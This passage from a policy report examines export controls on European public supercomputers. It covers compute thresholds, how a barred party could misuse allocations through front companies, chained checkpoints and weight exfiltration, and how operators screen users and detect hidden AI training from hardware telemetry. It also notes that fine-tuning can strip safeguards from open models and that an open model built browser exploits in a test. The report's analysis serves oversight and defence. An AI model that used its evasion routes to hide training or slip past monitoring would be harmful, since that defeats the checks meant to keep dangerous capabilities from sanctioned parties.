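The change may affect other users more than it affects export control. A project for the Danish armed forces is not an export if the results stay in Denmark. But a host that runs security projects beside open research has more reason to worry about everyone with an account, so a civilian chemist could face closer checks because of somebody else's project.

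### How American rules reach a European machine

US export restrictions and sanctions reach LUMI's users through contracts. CSC says its agreements with American vendors, other subcontractors and software providers include them as terms. CSC must follow those terms, and it requires users to accept them too. A Finnish biologist can therefore be bound by terms that CSC agreed with a supplier, in a contract she has never seen.

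American law also applies directly to the equipment after it has left the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "re-export", which may need an American licence even if no American takes part. If CSC sold a retired rack of LUMI's processors to a university in Belgrade, it would have to check both American and European rules. American authorities can fine a foreign organisation for a violation or cut it off from American goods, which could easily harm a supercomputing centre more than a fine.

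The contracts may restrict more than the law does. BIS has long held that computing time is not an export, so a Chinese physicist who runs a small job on LUMI does not cause a re-export of its processors. But CSC's terms forbid any use of its services "against US export restrictions or sanctions". A cautious centre could read that phrase as covering people whom US export law would not restrict.

The difference matters most for countries that the United States restricts and the EU largely does not, such as China and Cuba. Cuba is particularly difficult because a 1996 EU regulation, the blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on the island unless the European Commission authorises it. The statute does not list the EAR, so a European centre that turns away a Cuban user should know exactly which American rule it is following.

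### The price of the best hardware, or a veto

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that centres have to accept these terms to get good machines. LUMI relies on AMD's chips and JUPITER on Nvidia's, and a European centre that rejected American conditions would have struggled to find anything comparable. Refusing would have slowed the work of climate scientists and chemists. In practice, the conditions also affect few users, because most work in countries that Washington considers friendly. The Council accepts part of this argument. In its January 2026 amendment, it asks EuroHPC to build on a European supply chain "as far as possible", while still using the best components.

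Critics can answer that a buyer normally knows the terms before signing, whereas American restrictions can change while the machine is running, and the governments that paid for it have no vote on the changes. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put LUMI's funders into two tiers. The November 2026 rule can require a licence for a new use of chips that a centre already owns. These critics see such terms as a foreign veto over a European public facility.

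An American order in June 2026 strengthened their case. According to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), the AI company Anthropic announced on 12 June that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models, including for users in Europe. The US Department of Commerce, to which BIS belongs, had ordered the suspension on national security grounds. The European Commission cautioned that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and called for measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

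The order is good evidence that being an ally does not guarantee continued access, but it is weaker evidence about a supercomputer in Kajaani. Anthropic could suspend its models because it controlled access to them, whereas LUMI is housed in Finland and controlled by a Finnish company. An order from Washington would leave LUMI's processors running, but it could cut off spare parts, software updates and technical support and, most importantly, prevent the purchase of the next machine. American control therefore takes effect more slowly on an installed supercomputer than on an online service, which gives a European centre some time to adapt, though it has few alternatives to switch to.

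Supporters of European chips want to create those alternatives. The Council went further in their direction than the Commission's July 2025 draft, which asked only for a supply chain that limited the risk of disruption, without specifying a European one. The governing regulation also lets the Board restrict which suppliers may bid for a machine, for reasons of security or strategic autonomy.

A chip designed in Europe could still be subject to American rules. SiPearl, a French company that develops processors for European supercomputers, relies on a factory in Taiwan, and BIS's controls can apply to chips made there. A machine with European processors could also contain American AI chips, network equipment or software, each with its own contract terms. A host would need to replace nearly all of these to escape American conditions completely.

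Scale is a further problem. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told TechSpot that cooperation between Canada and the EU was an obvious step, but he doubted that it would reduce American influence. He argued that as long as the United States builds gigawatt data centres, cooperation will help only if it leads to "massive buildouts". His argument is about the capacity to train leading AI models and is less persuasive for ordinary science. A European machine somewhat slower than the best American one could still run most of LUMI's weather, protein and materials projects, and its host could decide whether to admit a Cuban or Chinese user under European law alone.

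## Whether shared supercomputers are a route to advanced AI training

A supercomputer suited to weather and protein research can also train AI models, including some that the US government wants to keep from Chinese companies. A barred party, such as a sanctioned institute, would have to apply for computing time through a front company or a cooperative principal investigator. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much computing it would gain. Allocations may be too small and too visible to matter, or public machines may now be so large that even a modest share of one is useful.

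### How much computing a leading model needs

Developers describe the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. To estimate it, multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run in seconds and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. A well-run project might reach 40 per cent. With 760 H100s, roughly the number at which the US licence requirement of November 2026 begins, a 90-day run comes to

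760 × (989 × 10¹²) × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is close to the 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations that OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 in 2022, according to *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024). It is about a quarter of 10²⁵ operations. Above that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and its developer has extra safety duties.

The leading models of 2026 took far more computation to train. Our World in Data reported on 2 December that GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, had the highest estimate in a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Anthropic seems to need less, as its chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). About half of the notable models in the database,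 including many of the newest, have no figure, so any ranking is incomplete.

| Size of training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s | Time on all of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 385 days | 12 days |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10.5 years | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 99 years | 3.1 years |

These times assume 40 per cent utilisation and 24,000 H100-class chips in JUPITER. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could nearly halve the times, because an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

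A customer with 760 chips therefore cannot keep up with the leading companies. The whole of JUPITER could match the computing used to train most Claude models in a few months, but only if the Jülich centre stopped every other project. The gap is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while a supercomputer usually keeps the same chips for several years. Epoch AI puts an Anthropic and Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100s, nearly thirty times JUPITER.

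A model trained with a tenth of the operations is not necessarily much less capable, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried about Anthropic's figure and suggested that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous, or might be already. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that whether small clusters are dangerous depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. Nobody has settled that amount. If it falls as methods improve, an allocation on an existing machine will become more valuable to a barred party.

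### Models that public machines have trained

Developers have already trained fairly large language models on public supercomputers. The largest of the runs compared here produced Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters from ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives the training compute as 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the AI Act threshold.

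CSCS trained Apertus on Alps, a national machine with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with an H100-class processor. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours, using up to 4,096 chips at a time. These figures imply a utilisation of about 32 per cent, so the 40 per cent in the table is a little high. At the same rate per chip, 760 chips could have trained Apertus in about eleven months.

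The Latvian company Tilde had 2 million chip-hours on LUMI for a multilingual model. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* calculates that this could have supplied at most 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, with every chip running at full speed throughout. At 40 per cent of full speed, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴. According to LUMI, Tilde was one of four start-ups that won an EU competition and shared 8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo over twelve months.

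Research groups usually train much smaller models. *Register Always Matters* (2025), a study of how the type of text in the training data affects a language model, used 64 of LUMI's chips for 84 hours per model. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes about 10²¹ operations by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. On JUPITER, the brain-imaging project *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) used between 64 and 256 chips at a time to train models on the microscopic structure of the human brain.

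| Model | Machine | Chips | Time | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Alps | Up to 4,096 GH200 | About 3 months | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Tilde's language model | LUMI | 2 million chip-hours in all | Up to 12 months | At most 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Brain-imaging models | JUPITER | 64 to 256 GH200 | 316,000 chip-hours in all | 9.4 × 10²² |
| Language model, 1.7 billion parameters | LUMI | 64 MI250X | 84 hours | About 10²¹ |

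Each AMD chip in LUMI contains two processors that software treats separately. *Register Always Matters* counts both, so it reports twice as many "GPU hours" as a centre that counts whole chips would. An operator that sets a limit in GPU-hours therefore has to specify whether it is counting whole chips or the processors inside them.

### What an applicant can get

The main public route to AI computing in Europe is now the AI Factories, centres that combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and engineering help. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 of them and 13 smaller partner sites called "antennas", and advertises free support for start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. The Joint Undertaking reserves up to 30 per cent of its share of computing time for industrial AI and up to 25 per cent for AI in science, according to a EuroHPC presentation, *AI Factories Access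 Policy* (2025).

Companies can apply in three ways. Playground is for beginners, Fast Lane for users who already know supercomputers, and Large Scale for projects that need more than 50,000 chip-hours. Researchers have their own AI route and can also apply for Regular or Extreme Scale Access. The limits and decision times below come from IT4Innovations. The last column shows how much computation the largest allocation would supply, assuming H100-class chips, four per node as on JUPITER, and 40 per cent utilisation.

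| Access mode | Largest allocation | Time to decision | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 chip-hours | 2 working days | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Fast Lane | 50,000 chip-hours | 4 working days | 7 × 10²² |
| AI for Science | 90,000 node-hours | 1 month | 5 × 10²³ |
| Regular Access, on JUPITER | 220,000 node-hours | 4 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Large Scale | 2.4 million chip-hours | 2 weeks | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
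| Extreme Scale | 3 million node-hours | 6 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

The same number of hours on Leonardo's older A100 chips would supply about a third as many operations. The Extreme Scale figure is a theoretical maximum. IT4Innovations gives the limit without naming a machine, and the limit may apply only to nodes without AI chips.

The Large Scale mode deserves the most attention for possible misuse. A company can get half the computing used to train Apertus after a two-week review of the project's innovation and impact. If it spreads the hours over a year, it uses about 270 chips at a time, so even a Chinese-owned company would stay well below the American threshold on its own. If it uses all the hours within three months, it needs about 1,100 chips at a time and exceeds the threshold.

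As on EuroHPC's other routes, eligibility depends mostly on location. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list Armenia, Tunisia and Türkiye among the eligible countries. The criteria don't cover ownership, so the Helsinki start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen would meet them, although individual calls can add conditions. Playground and Fast Lane applicants are checked only for technical feasibility, and two or four working days leave little time to trace an owner. A mistake on these two routes would do limited harm, at least for training large models, because the allocations are small.

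One project will receive much more. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, an EU competition launched in February 2026, offered the winner up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, an announcement by FCT, the Portuguese science funding agency. A 2.5 per cent share of JUPITER and LUMI alone is equivalent to about 715 H100s, which would perform nearly 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Including EuroHPC's other machines probably brings the total above 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium* names the winner, a group that will train an open model with more than 400 billion parameters.

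Europe's public supercomputers can train a model that the AI Act would presume to pose a systemic risk, and the Commission intends them to do so. But the winner of a single, highly publicised competition is unlikely to be a front for a sanctioned laboratory.

### The planned gigafactories

The next generation of facilities could train models as large as today's leading ones. The largest AI Factories should each have around 25,000 advanced AI chips, and the European Commission has mentioned about 100,000 for an AI gigafactory. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, one gigafactory could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month and match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about nine months.

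In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU invited consortia to build and run up to seven AI gigafactories. Applications closed on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners early in 2027, and operations should begin within 18 months of selection. EuroHPC JU and several participating states will buy computing time for public and private users resident in those states. Companies will lead the consortia and supply much of the money, with more than 20 billion euros of private investment expected across the EU.

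Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026) reported in October that Chinese companies may not take part in the call, whereas American, British, Japanese and Indian ones may. This ban applies to the companies that develop the gigafactories, but does not settle who may rent computing time once they are running. Some third-country customers will need approval from each site's public governance body, but it is less clear how this would work for a European start-up with a Chinese parent. If the operator overlooks such a customer, the Chinese group could gain far more from the gigafactory than from any allocation on LUMI.

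### Whether an allocation is worth having

For a large Chinese AI company, the public machines of 2026 are a poor route to a leading model. Even the biggest industrial allocation supplies less than half a per cent of the computing used for GPT-6 Astra, and the company has better options. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to China. Stewart (2026), in the same publication, described trade data suggesting that smugglers moved 3 billion dollars' worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Even at 40,000 dollars a chip, that would be 75,000 chips, three times as many as JUPITER has. A company that buys smuggled chips can also use them for years, without writing a scientific proposal or a final report.

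An institute in Iran or North Korea cannot rely on a domestic AI industry, so a year of Large Scale access could be the most computing it ever gets. It could use that access to train a model with about as many total operations as GPT-3.5, and the model would probably be better because methods have improved since 2022. The view that allocations are too small to matter therefore holds for the parties with the most resources but is much weaker for others.

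Limits on the size of an allocation also restrict training less than they seem to, because one training run can continue across several allocations. A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which training can resume. Coles and colleagues describe how each Apertus job on Alps saved a checkpoint shortly before its time ran out, and the next job continued from it. Someone with three successive Large Scale allocations could use the same method to train a model with about 10²⁵ operations, moving the checkpoint between machines if necessary.

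The argument that staff would notice a large training run is stronger. During the Apertus project, CSCS staff reassigned nodes by hand, moved the training data to faster storage and wrote code to fix a fault in the model's software. Preparing the data slowed the file system for other users, and at one point the project checked so many websites that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. It is hard to imagine a team using thousands of chips for three months without the centre's staff knowing.

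But they would know only that an approved AI project was running, not who would receive the model. A cooperative PI could accurately describe a run as training a language model for Portuguese or Turkish, and leave out only the institute abroad that supplied the data and expects the weights. A run the size of the one in *Register Always Matters*, which used 64 chips for three and a half days, would hardly stand out from the physics jobs around it.

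### Dangerous models that need little computing

Much of the work that worries governments does not require a leading model. Some of it can be done by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task or subject. *Teaching Llama a New Language Through Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer* (2024) describes how a team used four of LUMI's chips to adapt Llama, a language model from the American company Meta, to Estonian. The language training took 1,184 GPU-hours and about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fifty-thousandth of the AI Act threshold. Teaching the model to follow instructions took another 80 GPU-hours. A single Playground allocation would cover both steps almost four times over.

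According to *Apertus*, further training can also undo any safeguard that developers build into a model whose weights are public. The Apertus developers therefore filtered the training data instead of relying only on teaching the finished model to refuse harmful requests. A barred party can start from someone else's open model and add what it needs, or use the model as it is. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without any extra training.

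President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so neither threshold is in force, but the lower one is still a useful sign of how much less computing officials thought a dangerous biological model might need. 760 H100s can perform 10²³ operations in less than four days. The largest Fast Lane allocation, which a company can get in four working days, supplies about 70 per cent of those operations.

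Training the brain-imaging models on JUPITER took a similar amount of computation, 9.4 × 10²² operations. Those models are harmless, and a tool for designing pathogens could easily need more or less. Still, the comparison shows that biological projects of this scale are routine on shared machines, and that nobody could identify a dangerous one by the amount of computation it uses.

Surrogate models are even harder to find this way. A surrogate is a neural network trained to imitate a slow physics simulation. Engineers run the full simulation perhaps a few thousand times with different inputs and train the network on the results. The network can then predict how a new design will perform in a fraction of a second. Engineers use surrogates for aircraft wings and fusion experiments, and a weapons designer could use one to compare warhead or missile designs. The network is often small enough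 to train on one or a few nodes. Most of the computing goes into the simulations, which use conventional processors or 64-bit arithmetic and so may not be counted as AI computing.

A volume threshold therefore does little to catch fine-tuning, biological design or surrogates. Lowering it would not help much, because a threshold of 10²⁰ operations would cover nearly every AI project at a university. A centre has to ask what the model is for, what data it is trained on and who will receive it, so it again faces the difficulties of judging projects by purpose.

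Refusing a LUMI account to someone who needs only four chips may achieve little, because that person can rent them from a cloud company or buy a gaming computer. This is a good argument against elaborate checks on small fine-tuning projects. It is less convincing for surrogates of weapons physics, because they are trained on thousands of simulations of the kind governments build supercomputers to run. LUMI may be more useful to a missile designer for running ordinary physics simulations than for training AI.

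### How the weights leave the machine

To use a trained model, a barred party usually has to copy its weights, which takes far less time than training the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Downloading it takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection. CSCS's external link carries 400 gigabits per second and could in principle transfer the file in about three seconds.

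The user can copy the file of weights to her own computer, send it to another computing centre or upload it to a public repository. A transfer of 140 gigabytes would not stand out at a centre where the training data for Apertus alone filled 63 terabytes, 450 times as much. She can also run the model on the supercomputer and send only its answers abroad. If the model is a surrogate, the recipient might want only a short list of the best designs.

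In Sweden, NAISS bans the transfer of weights to restricted countries and organisations by any of these routes. The ban covers knowledge gained from the work and extends to "third-party computational environments", which would include another supercomputer. NAISS also warns that export controls may apply to inference services, which use a trained model to answer requests.

Read literally, the ban covers much more than the risky cases. Because American restrictions cover China, a Swedish biologist could break it by sending a colleague in Beijing a model that recognises birdsong. Publishing weights openly also conflicts with the ban, as it does with LUMI's. EU dual-use law is narrower and raises no concern about a birdsong model, though it might about a surrogate model that reproduces the controlled performance of a listed turbine.

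European funders encourage open publication of the large models. LUMI expected the four winning start-ups to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their findings, and anyone will be able to download the EUROPA consortium's model. A barred party that only wants a good general model can therefore wait for the release and does not need an account. But waiting would not give it a model trained on data of its own choosing for a purpose that no European funder would support.

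US export controls used to list some AI model weights as a separate item. The entry, ECCN 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS did not enforce it and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains.

For shared supercomputers, the removal changes little in practice. Training Apertus took about a fifteenth of the entry's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its developers published the weights, which would have exempted it anyway. According to Epoch AI, the first model above the threshold was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. Before the removal, an operator like CSC might have had to consider the entry if a company had stored a leading closed model on its machine.

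Transferring weights can still break sanctions, and the American and European catch-all controls can still apply if the model is for a weapons programme. NAISS's users also remain bound by the promise they signed, whatever happens to the American entry that made it look necessary. NAISS could now narrow that promise to weights that contain listed technology or are going to a sanctioned recipient. This would exempt the birdsong model without giving up much protection.

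The American rules now focus on who receives the computing, so it can matter when the parties agree to share a model's weights. If a Danish university trains a model and only then decides to send it to a partner in Shanghai, the computing threshold probably does not apply. It might apply if the two had agreed on the transfer before training. The file would be identical in both cases, so the centre could tell them apart only if it knew about the agreement.

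## Whether operators can check who is computing and what they run

A centre can usually confirm a user's name, often confirm their employer, and record how many chips a job used. It has much more trouble finding out what a calculation is for, and its own records would not show an agreement to send a trained model to Shanghai. This affects the choice between the four approaches, because a rule that depends on a fact nobody can check works no better than a signed declaration.

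### Identity proofing and federated login

Computing centres rarely meet their users in person. Most rely on federated login, in which a researcher signs in with a university account and the university tells the centre who she is. According to AARC's *eID assurance model suitability assessment*, the researcher's home institution is "primarily responsible for identity assurance".

Researchers can use a university account to access LUMI only if the institution has checked their identity at the medium or high level of the REFEDS Assurance Framework, an international standard, and confirms this at each login, according to WAYF's *Accessing LUMI will require secure identities from institutions*. Aalborg University in Denmark checks identities electronically. The researcher logs in to her university account and then to MitID, the national electronic ID, and the university uses her civil registration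 number to verify that both belong to the same person.

According to Sjöström, LUMI required no particular level of assurance from users in mid-2022 and made one mandatory only in 2023. GÉANT's *The journey to knowing your users* (2023), a presentation from the organisation that links Europe's research networks, reported that the consortium had accepted the idea well and that half the partners had already declared their login federations' support.

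Federated login suits the Swedish approach better than the American one, because a university normally sends the user's name, e-mail address and affiliation, but not citizenship. In a presentation on LUMI's access system, Sjöström (2023) said that users from embargoed countries were not allowed. A login can confirm that a user complies with this rule only if "from" refers to the employer's country. A centre that excludes people by nationality has to ask for a passport or trust what the user enters in a form.

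### The break-ins of 2020

Checking a person's identity once does not show who is using the account a year later. In May 2020, intruders used login credentials stolen from researchers to get into academic supercomputers in several European countries, including Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Some centres took their machines offline for days or weeks. Many researchers had accounts at more than one centre, so a theft at one site could give intruders access to others.

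Checking every one of those researchers' passports would not have prevented the break-ins. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, addresses the problem more directly. INL issues a token for this purpose to everyone who connects from outside the laboratory, and it immediately closes any account that its user shares. European practice is less uniform. An undated GÉANT page describes such logins, and extra identity verification, as still "in pilot" for MyAccessID, the shared login service that LUMI uses.

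LUMI expects that people will be able to sign in to several EuroHPC machines with one home identity. A stolen login could then reach more machines, though operators would also be able to shut it off in one place once someone noticed the misuse. MyAccessID tells British users that incident response begins with the principal investigator (PI) or the service provider, but a PI may not know that a student's account is in use overnight.

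### Matching names against sanctions lists

Once a centre has a reliable name for a user, it can begin restricted-party screening. Arabic, Persian, Russian and Chinese names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so screening software looks for similar names, because a search for identical ones would miss many people. The software removes accents and titles and allows for different name orders. It then compares the user's name with every listed name and alias, scores each pair for similarity, and flags any pair above a threshold for a person to review.

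One common score counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

Changing two of the eight letters in "Mohammed" gives "Muhammad", another spelling of the same name, for a similarity score of 0.75. Changing one of the six letters in "Karimi" gives "Karami", a different Iranian surname, for a score of 0.83. Any threshold low enough to match the first pair therefore also matches the second. Commercial programs use better methods, such as tables of known spellings, but they involve the same trade-off between missing listed people and flagging innocent ones. Even an exact match can be false, since thousands of people may share a common name.

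Suppose a centre has 10,000 users, 10 of whom are on a list. The error rates are invented for illustration. A loose threshold flags 90 per cent of the listed users and 2 per cent of the others. A strict threshold flags 60 per cent of the listed users and 0.2 per cent of the others. In the last row, the centre uses the loose threshold and then compares dates of birth, which clears 95 per cent of the false matches but also one listed user whose date of birth is wrong on the list.

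| Method | Listed users found | Listed users missed | False matches | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |
| Strict threshold | 6 | 4 | 20 | 23% |
| Loose threshold and date of birth | 8 | 2 | 10 | 44% |

With the loose threshold alone, 96 per cent of the people flagged are not listed and only have a name similar to a listed one. If each review takes 20 minutes, the 209 matches take about 70 hours, against 6 hours for the 18 that remain after checking dates of birth. Ten listed users among the 10,000 is also a generous assumption. With only one, the loose threshold would still produce about 200 false matches.

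False matches do not affect all users equally. An Iranian or Syrian researcher may have to prove repeatedly that she is not the person on the list, while a Dane called Sørensen will probably never hear from the screening office. A centre can reduce this burden by recording the matches it has cleared and, when a list changes, comparing its users only with the new entries. It also needs dates of birth, which university logins do not usually supply. Collecting them means holding more personal data, but it would spare many people a needless investigation.

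### Employers and owners

A federated login confirms a user's employer as well as their name, and it normally stops working when the employer closes the account. Some centers have other rules for users who change jobs or leave a project. Idaho National Laboratory disables accounts after 180 days without a login and requires users to report a new affiliation promptly. Oak Ridge's 2008 agreement required the principal investigator to tell the National Center for Computational Sciences when a member left the project.

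None of these checks would reveal a user's second post. The Stockholm physicist with an honorary position at a listed institute would log in through her Swedish university, which might not know about the honorary position. Her recent papers are a better source, because authors often list all their affiliations. Checking them takes perhaps ten minutes, which is reasonable for a project on rocket nozzles but a poor use of time for all 10,000 users.

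Checking companies requires different records. INL's exclusion extends to companies that a listed country owns or controls, or that act on its behalf. A company register might show that the Helsinki start-up has a parent in Shenzhen, but a university office could fail to find the owner if the chain of holding companies runs through a country that keeps shareholder records private. The centre can then ask the company for documents showing who owns it, and refuse the account if it does not provide them.

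### Login location and software licences

A centre can use a database to look up the country of the internet address behind each connection, which is easy to automate. INL investigates any breach it detects of its rule on login locations and grants exceptions only in writing. But an address shows where a connection enters the public internet, which is not always where the user is, and the databases contain mistakes. A login from an unexpected country is therefore a good reason to question the user but weak grounds for an accusation, and even a login from an expected country proves little about where the user is.

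Centres have firmer control over the software they install themselves. They can limit a commercial or listed program to a named group of users, and add someone only after seeing a licence. INL sometimes asks for proof of an end-user licence, and in limited cases it gives a researcher with two affiliations separate accounts to keep licensed code and confidential data apart. Restricting access to a group also addresses much of the concern about making listed software available to users abroad, because only approved people can open the directory. It doesn't restrict programs that users bring, which may be most of the programs that matter for these controls on a research machine.

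### What job records show

Operators generally know little about a job beyond its user, time, size and name, and the name of the program's file (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025, *SIREN*). Users choose both names, and many never change the default file name, "a.out". For a program written in Python, the usual language for AI, the file name identifies only the Python interpreter.

SIREN is an attempt to do better, and the team tested it on LUMI with CSC. It attaches a small piece of code to each program as it starts and records the libraries the program loads, the compiler that built it and a "fuzzy hash" of its file. An ordinary hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the file changes, whereas a fuzzy hash combines fingerprints of many pieces of the file, so two versions of the same program get similar hashes. The software then counts the changes between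 two hashes, much as name screening does with names, and converts the count into a score from 0 to 100. A new version of a known weather model should score high against the old one even if the user has renamed it.

Twelve volunteers used SIREN between December 2024 and March 2025, running 13,448 jobs with more than 2.3 million processes. Lost network messages left gaps in the records of about 0.02 per cent of the jobs. The trial shows that a centre can collect this information on a real machine. It provides little evidence about misuse, because people who intend to misuse a machine are unlikely to volunteer for monitoring.

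Jakobsche and colleagues list detecting work that departs from an allocation's purpose as a possible use of the fingerprint. That seems right for obvious departures, such as a protein project that starts running a rocket combustion program. However, the fingerprint describes the program and not the input, so an engineer who uses the same flow solver for an airliner and then for a missile produces the same fingerprint both times.

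### Recognising an AI training run

A centre can also identify work from how the hardware behaves. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides records of 3,430 jobs from a cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 chips. The jobs trained 26 kinds of neural network, for images, language and graphs. For each chip, the data contain one minute of readings from seven sensors, including power, temperature and memory use.

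The most accurate method was a random forest, a program that takes a majority vote among many decision trees. Tang and colleagues first reduced each minute of data to 28 numbers describing how the seven readings varied together. The forest identified the right network 93 per cent of the time from a minute in the middle of the job. No method did better than 83 per cent on the first minute, probably because most jobs begin by loading data in a similar way. A large job produced readings from several chips, so if readings from the same job were used both to train and to test the classifier, its accuracy on new jobs would be lower than these figures.

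These were all AI training jobs, so the experiment could not show whether a classifier can tell training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cast doubt on whether power use alone could distinguish them, since both draw a lot of power for long periods. It reported in April that no published study had measured how often such a method raises false alarms.

Two studies from later in the year had more encouraging results. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia's chips already report to their operators, sampled about once a second. They tested nine chip models from four generations and identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy overall, but much less reliably in the hardest cases, where someone had disguised it.

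Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work (including an idle chip). A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Because 510 recordings were of training, labelling every recording "training" would have been 55 per cent accurate.

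The method works because training repeats the same sequence of operations. In each step, the chip runs data forward through the network, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no backward pass or update, so it lacks this dip.

A detector developed for one kind of training may not recognise others. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a detector developed using only examples of Llama training. It recognised the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, but the training of an image network fell well outside the Llama pattern, and that of older BERT-type text models fell near the boundary. A centre that wants to detect the training of biological models or surrogates of physics simulations would need examples of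 that training.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, whereas a job on JUPITER may use hundreds that wait for one another. That scale could make jobs easier to recognize. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect the largest training runs to stand out by the number of chips they use, how steadily those chips run near peak speed, and the pattern of messages between them.

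Most of this research concerns a government inspector who does not trust the data centre. Checking is easier on a shared supercomputer, because the centre owns the sensors and only the user is untrusted. Operators are becoming interested. A talk by Francesco Antici and Jens Domke on detecting AI training jobs for security drew more than 120 people at a 2025 conference, according to SC25 (2025).

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes on a busy machine. If 3 per cent of the 13,448 jobs in the SIREN trial had been mislabelled, there would have been about 400 errors for twelve users in three months. A centre could avoid most of these by ignoring short jobs and combining the readings from each project before drawing a conclusion.

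Recognising that a job is AI training is still far easier than recognising its purpose. The pattern that identifies training comes from the arithmetic, which hardly changes if someone replaces photographs of crops with photographs of airfields. The MIT classifier could tell that a job was training a U-Net, a network that outlines objects in images, but not which objects. A model of harmless proteins and a model of toxins could likewise look identical. Classification is most useful for finding jobs that don't match a project's stated purpose. If a project won its allocation for ocean currents and spends three weeks training a language model, the centre can ask the PI why, and the PI may have a good reason.

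### Reviewing results

Centres mostly review summaries of a project's work. The results would be the best evidence of its purpose, but they may fill terabytes in formats that only the project team can read. INL requires outside users to renew their accounts every year with a description of their work, and treats the renewal as a new proposal. If someone approved for calculations of electrons in materials wants to simulate stars, INL expects a request before the work begins. The 2008 Oak Ridge agreement required at least one report a year, a new export-control review whenever a project's scope changed, and access to relevant files in an audit.

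A dishonest PI can leave relevant work out of a report, but the centre can compare the report with the job records. A report on several hundred short simulations does not explain one job that occupied 64 AI chips for four days. The comparison often comes too late to stop an export, since the team may have downloaded the files months earlier. The centre can still refuse a second allocation, which would hinder a team that needs more than one to finish a model.

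### Privacy and confidentiality

INL tells its users that they have no expectation of privacy. It may open any file without their knowledge, keep copies of their network traffic indefinitely and share what it finds with law enforcement. This gives the laboratory nearly complete freedom to investigate, but it also exposes researchers' unpublished ideas and private messages to strangers.

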